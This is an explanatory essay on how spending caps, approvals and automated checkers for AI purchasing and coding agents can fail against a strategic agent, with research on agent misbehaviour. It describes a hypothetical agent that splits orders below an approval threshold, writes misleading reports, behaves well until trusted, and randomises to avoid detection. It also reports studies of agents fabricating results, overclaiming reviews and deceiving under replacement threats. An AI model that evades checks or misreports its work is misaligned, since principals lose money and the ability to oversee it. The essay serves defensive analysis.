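# Why spending caps, confirmation prompts and human approval can fail against strategic AI agents

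## The agent, its safeguards and the ways it can go wrong

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more large language models, that takes actions as well as producing text. It places orders, pays invoices, negotiates with sellers or runs commands on a computer. The person or organisation it acts for is the principal. Principals rarely want to watch every step, so they use safeguards such as a spending cap, a confirmation prompt before important actions, and human approval for large amounts. Most of these safeguards are familiar from the control of employees.

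How much these safeguards matter depends on how much freedom the agent has. *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four levels of autonomy. An advisory agent only recommends. A supervised agent carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and humans approve the exceptions. A delegated agent acts across a broad range under a policy, and humans check on it periodically. A fully autonomous agent gets only goals and constraints. Caps and approvals matter most at the two middle levels.

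### A firm and its purchasing agent

Suppose a firm of sixty people lets an AI agent buy its office and workshop supplies. The agent reads requests from staff, compares suppliers, places orders and pays with a company card. Its budget is 10,000 dollars a month, and the card issuer declines any charge that would take the month's total over that limit. The firm's purchasing software also holds any single order above an approval threshold of 500 dollars until the office manager agrees to it. She decides based on a confirmation prompt, a short text in which the agent describes the order and asks for a yes or no. At the end of each month, the agent writes a report on what it bought and why. In most months, the manager reviews the purchases by reading only this report.

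(An approval threshold is not the same thing as a per-transaction limit. A payment above a per-transaction limit fails even if the manager would have agreed to it. This firm has no such limit.)

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which a manufacturer's procurement agent may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Misled by text on a supplier's web page, the agent buys from that supplier forty times at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. If every order had been at the limit, the manufacturer would have overpaid by about 333,000 rupees in total without any order exceeding it.

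### What the principal cannot see

Economists developed the theory of such arrangements with managers and shareholders in mind. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do a job and make some of the decisions it involves. Delegating those decisions makes the arrangement useful but also creates its main problem. The office manager lets the agent choose a supplier because she has no time to compare catalogues, and for the same reason she cannot easily tell whether the agent compared them well.

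Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not, such as a cheaper quote that the agent found and passed over. Hidden action is what the agent does out of the principal's sight. For example, the gloves arrive and the invoice adds up, but the invoice does not show whether the agent looked at one supplier or thirty.

Jensen and Meckling define agency cost as the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss. In a footnote, they count budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, as well as observation, so a spending cap is monitoring in their sense. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that it will compensate the principal if it does. Residual loss is the money value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and the best ones for the principal. In the firm, the manager's time on each approval is monitoring,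 and 50 dollars overpaid on an order that nobody questioned is residual loss. Bonding is harder to apply to software, which owns nothing it could forfeit. Darapaneni and colleagues use the word for constraints built into the agent.

They also write the trade-off down. Let $a$ be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, $c_r$ the cost of one review, $h$ the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and $\beta$ a measure of how far errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. The expected cost per action is then

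$$T(a) = c_r(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

When $h$ is smaller than $c_r$, the cost is lowest at $a^* = (c_r - h)/(2\beta h)$, or at full autonomy if that value exceeds one. Suppose a review costs the firm 6 dollars of the manager's time, an unreviewed order carries an expected loss of 1.80 dollars, and $\beta$ is 1.5. Then $a^*$ is about 0.78, and the manager should review roughly one order in five. If the expected loss rises to 4.80 dollars, she should review more than nine in ten. Darapaneni and colleagues present this as a conceptual model and say that nobody has measured its parameters.

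The input to watch is $h$, which depends, through $\beta$, on how much goes unreviewed but not on *which* orders the manager skips. That fits Darapaneni and colleagues' explicit assumption that an artificial agent "has no interests of its own". On their account, losses come from incomplete instructions, inputs the principal never sees and hidden action, and paying the agent to behave better doesn't prevent them. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, but the principal would very much want to know whether it is true.

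### Three ways to get a purchase wrong

An error-prone agent tries to do what the principal wants but sometimes fails, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the safeguards check. A technician asks for twelve boxes of gloves at 15 dollars each, 180 dollars in all. The agent misreads the unit and orders twelve cases of ten boxes, for 1,800 dollars. The order exceeds the threshold, and the manager stops it. The next week, a similar mistake might make the order too small, and the technician would get a single box.

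Systematic bias is a repeated deviation in one direction that needs no plan or intent. When the firm wants a monitor, the agent buys the first suitable one in the search results for 460 dollars, even though the same model costs 410 further down the page. It does this every time because training has taught it to favour whatever comes first.

A strategically divergent agent, or strategic agent for short, pursues something other than the principal's aim and takes the safeguards into account when choosing its actions and reports. Suppose it steers business towards one supplier, whose workbench costs 900 dollars when an equally good one costs 600. The agent orders the frame and the top separately, at 450 dollars each, so that neither order goes to the manager for approval. This is called splitting. In its monthly report, the agent then presents the two orders as meeting unrelated needs.

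A single purchase often isn't enough to tell which of the three kinds of agent made it, since any of them could buy an overpriced monitor. The difference appears when the principal changes a safeguard. Suppose the firm lowers its threshold from 500 dollars to 300. Mistakes over gloves are as frequent and as large as before. The monitor still costs 460 dollars, so the manager now sees it. But the workbench is split into four orders of 225 dollars, each below the new threshold.

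"Strategic" describes only that response. The agent need not be conscious, malicious or aware that it is doing wrong, since training that happened to reward orders for going through without delay could produce the same pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake, an outsider hijacks it with planted instructions, or it is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Overeagerness and honest mistakes fall under error or bias. A hijacked agent can behave strategically even though the strategy is someone else's. Darapaneni's misled procurement agent is a borderline case because the agent does not adjust to the limit, but whoever wrote the misleading text might have had the limit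 in mind.

### Where current products put the limit

A limit can be set in software outside the model, which the model cannot change, or written into the model's instructions. Fireblocks, a company that holds digital currency for businesses, sets it outside the model. Its payment agent has no spending cap in its own code and holds no keys. The agent must ask Fireblocks to sign every payment, and Fireblocks checks each request against the customer's rules: a cap per transaction, a cap per hour or day, a list of permitted recipients, and human approval above a threshold. Even if somebody has set these rules badly, the agent cannot spend more than the balance of its account.

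Company cards for agents work in a similar way, but with some, the agent requests the card's cap itself. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, explains in its guide *Agent Cards* that the agent gets a new card number for each purchase. The number works at one merchant, up to the amount the agent requested, and expires after the first authorisation or after twelve hours. The business using the agent sets a separate limit on the fund behind the card. Mercury, a competitor, has a human create the card, and the agent cannot raise its own limit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*.

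The payment company Stripe offers a wallet through which an agent can request money from a customer's saved cards. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes limits per transaction, per day and per thirty days, and the agent can look up how much of each it has used and how much remains. This helps an error-prone agent avoid failed payments, but a strategic agent could use it to know exactly how much it could still spend.

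The confirmation step can be much weaker than the spending limit. A ready-made prompt that Ramp offers customers who shop through ChatGPT includes the line "Confirm the order summary with me before clicking buy." This is an instruction to the model to stop, but it does not itself block the payment. In another set of instructions, Ramp lets the agent judge whether a change of plan departs far enough from the approved scope, budget or funding that it should ask again.

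Anthropic draws the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The program around the model enforces the permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model attempts. A rule that matches the text of a command covers the form the model usually produces, and Anthropic warns users not to treat it as a security boundary around the program that the command runs. For that, it points them to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts file and network access however the command is written.

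### Who asks, and in whose words

An agent using Stripe's wallet gets no payment credential until the customer approves its request, so it can't skip asking. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a person had to review every request at launch, but the company planned to let people choose when agents could act without review.

Coding agents ask less often. OpenAI says that under the common `on-request` setting, its coding agent Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's boundary. The protection then depends on where that boundary is set. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox without review, 720 went to review, and the reviewer refused 7.

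That reviewer was another model. Both companies now offer automated checkers in place of a person, partly because of approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode, which uses such a checker, would be the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August. Human review resumes after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

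The agent usually writes much of what the reviewer reads about a purchase. Stripe requires the agent to explain what it is buying and why in at least 100 characters, and customers see this text when they decide whether to approve the purchase. The agent can also add line items and totals. It supplies the seller's name when it pays with a virtual card number, but in two other payment flows Stripe's system identifies the seller.

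AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for purchases by agents, treats the agent as a potential attacker. When the user is present, the agent still assembles the document that the user signs, but the merchant signs the contents of the basket, and a "trusted surface" shows the purchase to the user. The trusted surface is a screen that runs on deterministic code with no language model. When the user is absent, the agent completes the purchase under constraints that the user approved earlier, and other parties check the result against those constraints.

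The two automated checkers also differ in how much of the agent's own account they receive. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's commands, their results and the agent's updates to the user, but not its hidden reasoning.

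Neither company presents its checker as a complete defense against a strategic agent. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it had examples. It wrote that it was not then seeing misaligned models in practice, but that it expects the classifier to block the same actions whatever their cause. Trębacz and colleagues warn explicitly against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming, because a model that hides its intent can submit a request that looks benign or do harm inside the sandbox.

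### Where the records go

Ramp's agent attaches the receipt, writes the memo and assigns the accounting category for its own purchases. But Ramp also records each purchase as a transaction on the company's fund, with an audit log entry that attributes it to the agent. Fireblocks goes further and tells finance teams to reconcile the digital currency's public ledger with the records of the service that settles the payment, so that the accounts do not depend on the agent's own reporting.

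Under AP2, the agent receives the receipt for the basket. The receipt for the payment goes to the agent, the company that provided the payment credential and, in some cases, the card network. The user does not receive either receipt directly, although the other parties can produce their copies in a dispute.

### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

Records matter partly because American law gives the principal little protection against an agent that exceeds its instructions. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for what that party does with them. The law presumes that an electronic transfer from a consumer's account is authorised once the consumer has handed over the credentials, even if the agent then goes beyond what the consumer intended. Consumers have more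 protection with credit cards, since they can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. A business that sends payment orders through its bank has less protection, because the payment generally binds the customer, even when nobody authorised it, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

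The dispute between the user and the company that provides the agent remains unsettled. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

So the firm with the purchasing agent can't count on getting its money back, and it needs to know which of its safeguards depend on something the agent says or chooses. The card issuer adds up the month's charges without asking the agent. The 500-dollar test also runs outside the model, but the agent chooses the size of each order. The manager makes her own decision about approval, but she bases it on a description the agent wrote. Her only source for the monthly report is the agent itself.

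## Why protection against random errors does not carry over to chosen actions

The office manager can estimate what honest mistakes cost the firm. Suppose the agent places 200 orders a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, a wrong order loses 90 dollars on average, and half of the wrong orders slip through the safeguards. She should then expect to lose 180 dollars a month. For $n$ orders, an error rate $e$, an average loss $\bar{\ell}$ and a share $m$ that slips through, the formula is

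$$L_{\text{random}} = n \, e \, \bar{\ell} \, m$$

A strategic agent needs a different formula, because it chooses its harmful orders. Let $S$ be the set of plans for the month that would get past the safeguards, and $\ell(a)$ the loss from plan $a$. The most the firm can lose is

$$L_{\text{strategic}} = \max_{a \in S} \ell(a)$$

Staff would probably complain if goods never arrived, so suppose the worst plan in $S$ is to buy everything from the favoured supplier, which charges 900 dollars for what costs 600 elsewhere, and to keep every order below 500 dollars. On a budget of 10,000 dollars, the firm overpays by about 3,333 dollars.

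If the manager starts catching three-quarters of the wrong orders instead of half, the figure for random errors falls from 180 dollars to 90. The figure for the agent's plan stays at 3,333 dollars unless the additional orders she catches include the ones in that plan.

The maximum is an upper bound on the firm's loss, since the plan that best serves the agent's aim may harm the firm less than the worst plan would. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models this with an attacker and a defender. An attack on target $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. If it succeeds, the attacker gains $a_i$ and the defender loses $d_i$. The attacker chooses the target with the highest $a_i p_i$, and the defender knows her own losses but not his payoffs. A manager who doesn't know what her agent is after is in much the same position, and the maximum is the only figure that holds whatever the agent's aim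 is.

The choice of formula affects where a manager should spend her time. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the problem of dividing a limited defence budget between sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread it to lower the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Suppose most of a firm's mistakes involve consumables, but no plan involving consumables could lose more than 400 dollars a month. Software subscriptions almost never go wrong by accident but could hide a loss of 2,000. A manager worried about mistakes should check consumables, but one worried about a strategic agent should start with subscriptions.

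The manager usually doesn't know whether her agent is strategic or just makes honest mistakes. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models defenders in a similar position. In the simplest version for the first firm, the manager assigns a probability $s$ to the agent being strategic and weights the loss from each type of agent by its probability. At $s$ = 5 per cent, honest mistakes and deliberate overpayment each add about 170 dollars a month to the expected loss. Nobody has a good estimate of $s$ for current agents, although *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates strategic deception as "weakly plausible".

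### Three checks and a thousand options

People often respond to imperfect safeguards by adding more of them. Darapaneni and colleagues write that if each layer $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of bad orders and the layers fail independently, the share that gets through is the product of the $m_i$. Three such checks that each miss 10 per cent let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of bad orders. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to ten independent techniques. If each fails one time in ten, all ten fail together one time in ten billion, far less often than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

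The 0.1 per cent applies to a bad order that came up by chance. Now suppose the agent can choose among 1,000 possible harmful orders, each with the same 0.1 per cent chance of being one that all three checks miss. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one order would pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A fourth check of the same quality cuts the agent's chance of finding an option that passes every check to about 10 per cent. But that chance rises back to 63 per cent if the agent has 10,000 options, which it can get by combining twenty suppliers, twenty-five products and twenty order sizes.

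The calculation overstates the probability of a gap because many of the options are near-copies of each other, and a check that stops one will often stop the rest. If the 1,000 options fall into 50 groups whose members all pass or all fail together, the probability of a gap is only about 5 per cent. The risk depends on how many substantially different harmful orders the agent can place, which is hard to estimate from outside.

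### What the agent has to know

The 63 per cent is the chance that a gap exists, but to exploit the gap, the agent also has to know which order passes. An agent that knows nothing about the checks and picks one of the 1,000 orders at random has only a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing one that passes. It can improve its chances if it knows the rules, can see which earlier orders passed, or can try again after a refusal without consequences. Some products provide part of this information. The Stripe wallet, for example, lets an agent look up its remaining allowance.

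The penalty for getting caught also affects whether an agent makes an attempt. Suppose a successful order is worth $G$ to the agent, a failed one carries a penalty $C$, and the agent believes the order will pass with probability $q$. The attempt is worthwhile on average only if $qG > (1-q)C$. For a blind guess with a 0.1 per cent chance of passing, a penalty of about a thousandth of the gain is enough to deter the agent. The penalty has to equal the gain if the agent is 50 per cent sure, and be nine times the gain if it is 90 per cent sure. So a modest penalty that deters an agent from guessing may hardly deter one that has worked out the rules.

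An agent that dislikes risk would hold back sooner. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, by Qian, Haskell and Tambe, cites studies that found risk-averse attackers, such as terrorist groups, in some domains. But it is unclear what $C$ would be for software. It could be the loss of access or replacement by another model, but it is close to zero if the principal treats every failed attempt as an honest mistake.

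In the calculation, whether the manager misses a bad order depends only on the order, so one that passes today would also pass tomorrow. If she instead picks orders at random for a closer look, the agent can know the odds but can't know in advance which orders she will pick.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, work through an example of what information is worth to an attacker. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. The attacker can carry out only one, so without further information he chooses B. A successful attack would kill 1 million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the toll from either attack to 200,000.

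But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. Then he attempts B with probability 0.6 and otherwise attempts A. Protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 576,000. The defender's best choice changes even though she has learned nothing new about either attack.

Brown and Cox add that an attacker who can research both attacks sometimes gives up because he learns that neither would work. By their own figures, before any defence, he succeeds 72 per cent of the time with this research and 60 per cent of the time with none, so this does not seem to be the case with the lowest risk, although they call it that. He now attacks in only 72 per cent of cases, so he no longer makes attempts that fail. This would be bad for the manager, because failed attempts would have warned her.

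A defender may still benefit from disclosing some of her safeguards. In Bier's model, the defender prefers to let the attacker see how she has divided her resources, because she can then steer him away from the targets she most wants to protect. A firm might reasonably announce that it compares prices on every large order but not disclose which small orders it checks.

### Three hundred clean tasks

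People often give an agent more freedom once it has done well for a while. For an error-prone agent this makes sense. If it fails on 1 per cent of tasks, independently each time, the chance that it completes 300 tasks without a failure is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. So 300 clean tasks are fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. (They are weak evidence against smaller rates. An agent that fails on 0.2 per cent of tasks has a 55 per cent chance of the same record.)

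A competent strategic agent that is waiting for a larger stake will almost always produce a clean record. Brown and Cox describe such an attacker using a patience parameter, the lowest probability of success at which he will act. A more patient attacker waits longer and succeeds more often when he acts.

Suppose the manager initially gives a 60 per cent chance to a careless agent with a 1 per cent error rate, 38 per cent to an agent that is both reliable and loyal, and 2 per cent to a patient strategic one. After 300 clean tasks, the chance of a careless agent has fallen to about 7 per cent, while the chance of a reliable and loyal agent has risen to 88 or 89 per cent and that of a strategic agent to nearly 5. The clean record has made carelessness much less likely, but a loyal agent is still nineteen times as likely as a strategic one, the same ratio as at the start.

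A clean record is some evidence of loyalty if the agent passed up good opportunities, because an impatient agent would have taken one. But if none of the 300 tasks involved more than 500 dollars, the record can't show what the agent would do with 9,000 dollars. A manager who raises the approval threshold because of that record may create the opportunity a patient agent was waiting for.

### The same distinction in older fields

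*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that designers must distinguish reliability failures from strategic deception. Computer scientists and risk analysts had to make similar distinctions long before AI agents existed.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how a computer system can keep working when some of its parts send conflicting information. They described the parts as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, when some are traitors who "may do anything they wish". With three generals, a single traitor makes the problem unsolvable. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell from these messages whether the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He has to obey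 the commander in case the commander is loyal. The other lieutenant has to do the same, so a disloyal commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

Without unforgeable signatures, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, so tolerating one traitor takes at least four generals and tolerating two takes at least seven. Signatures remove this limit because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else wrote. Lamport and colleagues concluded that protection against arbitrary failures inherently takes a lot of resources, and that the only way to reduce them is to assume something about how the parts fail. For example, designers often assume that a broken computer may stop responding but will never give a wrong answer.

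A "traitor" here is any component that fails in an arbitrary way, whether or not it intends anything. But when Lamport and colleagues discuss how to build the signatures, they treat malfunction and malice separately. Against a random malfunction, they suggest multiplying each message by a secret number and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $P$. A malfunctioning processor would then produce the right signature with probability $1/P$, about one in four billion if $P$ is $2^{32}$. If a malicious intelligence guides the processor, they say, designing the signature becomes a cryptography problem. The $1/P$ probability no longer applies, because an intelligent opponent can try to work out the secret number instead of guessing.

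*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) examines the short exchanges of messages, often only two to five, that computers use to identify each other and authorise transactions. It warns that a network under an opponent's control may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". One published protocol contained a serious flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham had helped to design, contained one that went unnoticed for seventeen. Ordinary use wouldn't have revealed either flaw, because the protocols worked as long as nobody exploited them. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts systems that face an opponent with Murphy's computer, which only has to withstand random faults and mistakes.

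Risk analysts argued over the same issue after the attacks of September 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which is essentially the first loss formula above with the probability of an attack in place of the error rate. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula could be a poor guide to spending. Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended this kind of analysis, arguing that probabilities for terrorism are conditional on current knowledge, just as they are for natural disasters or engineered systems.

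Brown and Cox replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are too hard. He then carries out the third, so the ranking is wrong because he responded to it.

Past data can mislead in a similar way, because an attack's success rate depends partly on who chose it. In another of their invented examples, type A attacks have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B attacks only 11 per cent, mainly because skilled attackers nearly always chose A. Both groups did better with B. Skilled attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, and unskilled attackers 5 per cent with A and 10 per cent with B. If a defender concentrates on A and pushes both groups to B, their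 success rates roughly double. A manager who decides what to guard against from the kinds of bad order that got through last year could make the same mistake.

Strengthening a check in one place does no harm elsewhere when errors are random, but it can when an attacker chooses the target. In Bier's model, protecting one target too well can divert attacks to a more valuable one. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, found that more defence can lead an attacker either to reduce his effort or to increase it to compensate.

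The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) largely agreed with the critics. It judged the department's models for natural hazards to be near the state of the art, but found none of its other methods adequate for supporting decisions. It also recommended looking for alternatives to representing intelligent adversaries with fixed probabilities. The analysts quoted in Newswise's *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* took a middle position. They thought the older methods could still help assess adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. That seems right for the firm too. Its error statistics can show what a bad order costs and how often a given check catches one, but not which order a strategic agent would choose.

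### Random errors are often correlated too

The contrast between random errors and chosen actions is not perfectly sharp, because real errors are rarely independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. It also cites evidence that language models from different vendors give the same answer in most of the cases that both get wrong. According to research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. So if all three of the firm's checks are language models, multiplying their miss rates is probably a mistake.

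Suppose a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that all three share. Then all three miss about 2 per cent of bad orders, twenty times the 0.1 per cent that independence would give. That sounds terrible, but in the firm's case the expected loss from honest mistakes rises only from 36 cents a month to about 7 dollars. Even if the checks always missed exactly the same orders, it would be 36 dollars. Correlation changes $m$, and the loss is still an average. A strategic agent that finds a way through can still cost the firm 3,333 dollars, and the 63 per cent chance that a way exists came from checks that were perfectly independent. (With correlated checks it is higher. At a 2 per cent miss rate, 100 independent options are enough for an 87 per cent chance.)

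Errors can also cluster in time, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. If the agent has the same 1 per cent error rate overall but makes its mistakes in bursts of ten, the chance of 300 clean tasks rises from 5 per cent to about 74 per cent. The manager can bring it back to about 5 per cent by waiting for 3,000 clean tasks, but a longer wait doesn't help if the agent is prepared to wait as well.

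She can also measure how far her checks overlap by counting how many of a sample of known mistakes got past all three. This gives her a usable estimate of $m$ for future mistakes of the same kind, but it doesn't show her the worst order that would pass, which may never have occurred. Finding that order takes a deliberate search, as in the "red team" exercises that the National Research Council describes, in which experts try to defeat the safeguards.

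## Whether current agents fail at random or in a direction

A red-team search takes up the office manager's time, and she has more reason to run one if agents like hers tend to fail in a particular direction. One way to find out is to give an agent the same task many times. Its failures are close to random if they differ from one attempt to the next, but not if it keeps going wrong in the same way.

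### The same question thirty times

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran this kind of test on Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

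The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and safety questions such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This was also true among attempts at the same question, where differences in difficulty between questions can't explain it. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in long attempts than in short ones, although both were about equally accurate.

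The effect of model size varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained its own models to imitate a simple optimisation procedure step by step. As these models grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be fairly good news for the manager, because caps and approvals work well against accidents. Averaging several answers helps too. With $E$ answers, variance falls to $1/E$ of its former size, while bias stays where it was. (This is harder with payments, which an agent can't make ten times and then average.)

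### What a variance share leaves out

Critics of the paper objected that bias can still do harm when variance makes up most of the error. Suppose the purchasing agent pays an average of 5 dollars above the market price per order, with a standard deviation of 45 dollars. The squared bias is 25 and the variance is 2,025, so nearly 99 per cent of the error is variance. But over many orders, the random errors mostly cancel out while the bias adds up. In a year of 2,400 orders, the firm would overpay by an average of 12,000 dollars, with a standard deviation of about 2,200.

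An agent that randomises on purpose can also have a high variance share. Suppose it adds 100 dollars for its favoured supplier on one order in twenty, chosen at random. The average overpayment is again 5 dollars, the variance is 475, and the variance share is 95 per cent, even though every extra dollar goes to the same supplier. Randomising makes the agent harder to catch, just as it makes the manager's spot checks harder to avoid.

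Errors from an agent that always steered towards the same wrong outcome would show up as bias, but only if the test gave the agent a chance to make them. An agent would look harmless on this measure if it behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

The paper's method needs a known right answer, so it reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden aims. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's failure to do what its training rewarded and the training's failure to reward what people wanted. They believe their tasks contained little of the second kind, but they worry that it would come to dominate where the training objective is poorly specified, as with an agent rewarded for getting orders through without delay. In a later summary for a general audience, they say that the pursuit of badly chosen training goals "remains a problem".

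### Dearer flights for richer users

Purchases are useful for studying bias because its effect can be measured in dollars. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to 32 invented users. The users made the same requests, such as help with travel to a meeting in Chicago, and had the same 200 options at the same prices. They differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, which the models could look up in a profile or work out from the users' emails.

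Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where the results were valid. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. Nobody had told the models to consider wealth. The flights they recommended to wealthy users cost on average $85 more than those they recommended without any personal information, and the flights they recommended to low-income users cost $51 less.

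The gap remained when users asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging 336 dollars to wealthy users and 128 dollars to low-income ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about 20 dollars. The models seldom disclosed that a cheaper flight was available. Priyanshu and colleagues don't claim that the models generally harmed wealthy travellers, some of whom may well prefer the better seat.

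Hiding the financial information removed most of the gap, but hiding other information usually didn't and sometimes widened it. GPT-5.5's gap on insurance grew by 40 per cent when the model had no access to employment details.

Priyanshu and colleagues do not assume that the models intend anything. The pattern looks like systematic bias, and a simple limit reduced it, as one would hope with a bias. When the user stated a maximum price in dollars, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

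### Reports that claim too much

Bias in the agent's reports is a bigger problem for the manager than bias in its purchases, because she may read only the reports. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks in which an honest agent would have reported a problem, either a broken tool or a missing or irrelevant file. They counted a case as "upward deception" when the agent's final report suggested a success that its actions didn't support.

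When the file-reading tool was disabled, the models answered without mentioning the failure in an average of 62.5 per cent of cases, ranging from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi-k2. When Guo and colleagues asked for a document that didn't exist, the models fabricated one and passed it off as real in 45 per cent of cases. GPT-5 never did so in that setting. It often wrote a substitute file, but said it was synthetic.

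These rates apply to tasks that the agent couldn't complete as asked, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary monthly report is false. When Guo and colleagues told three of the worst models not to guess and to report anything unusual, the rates fell from 64, 83 and 78 per cent to 25, 50 and 30 per cent. Dropping the demand for an answer in a fixed format also lowered the rates, but some firms' software needs that format. Guo and colleagues think models can give false reports without aiming to deceive, because training favours answers that look complete and an error message in the middle of a task is easy to overlook.

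Agents also misreport their work when nothing is broken. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 68 per cent of runs the agent didn't open every file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80 per cent of those runs, the final response claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

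Neither study counts the opposite mistake, in which an agent does the work but reports that it hasn't. So they can't show exactly how lopsided the misreporting is, though agents probably understate their work much less often.

### When a false report pays

Failures in a consistent direction could still come from bias. A strategic agent would also change its behaviour when the safeguards or the stakes change, and *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for that. The benchmark, from October 2026, contains 1,532 pairs of tasks across 28 professional settings. Both versions of a task have the same facts, tools and materials, but one adds a reason or an opening to deceive. The reason might be a threat of replacement, a reward or a conflict between two goals. The opening might be a weaker check, such as a system that verifies that the attachments are complete but not that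 the agent reviewed them as it claims.

Averaged over nine models, the deception rate rose from about 10 to 51 per cent in tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, from about 10 to 37 per cent in coding, and from 31 to 87 per cent in long tasks with many steps. Grok 4.5's rate on the long tasks rose from 3 per cent to nearly 100. A model, Claude Fable 5, judged the cases and agreed with human annotators 97 per cent of the time in a sample of 100.

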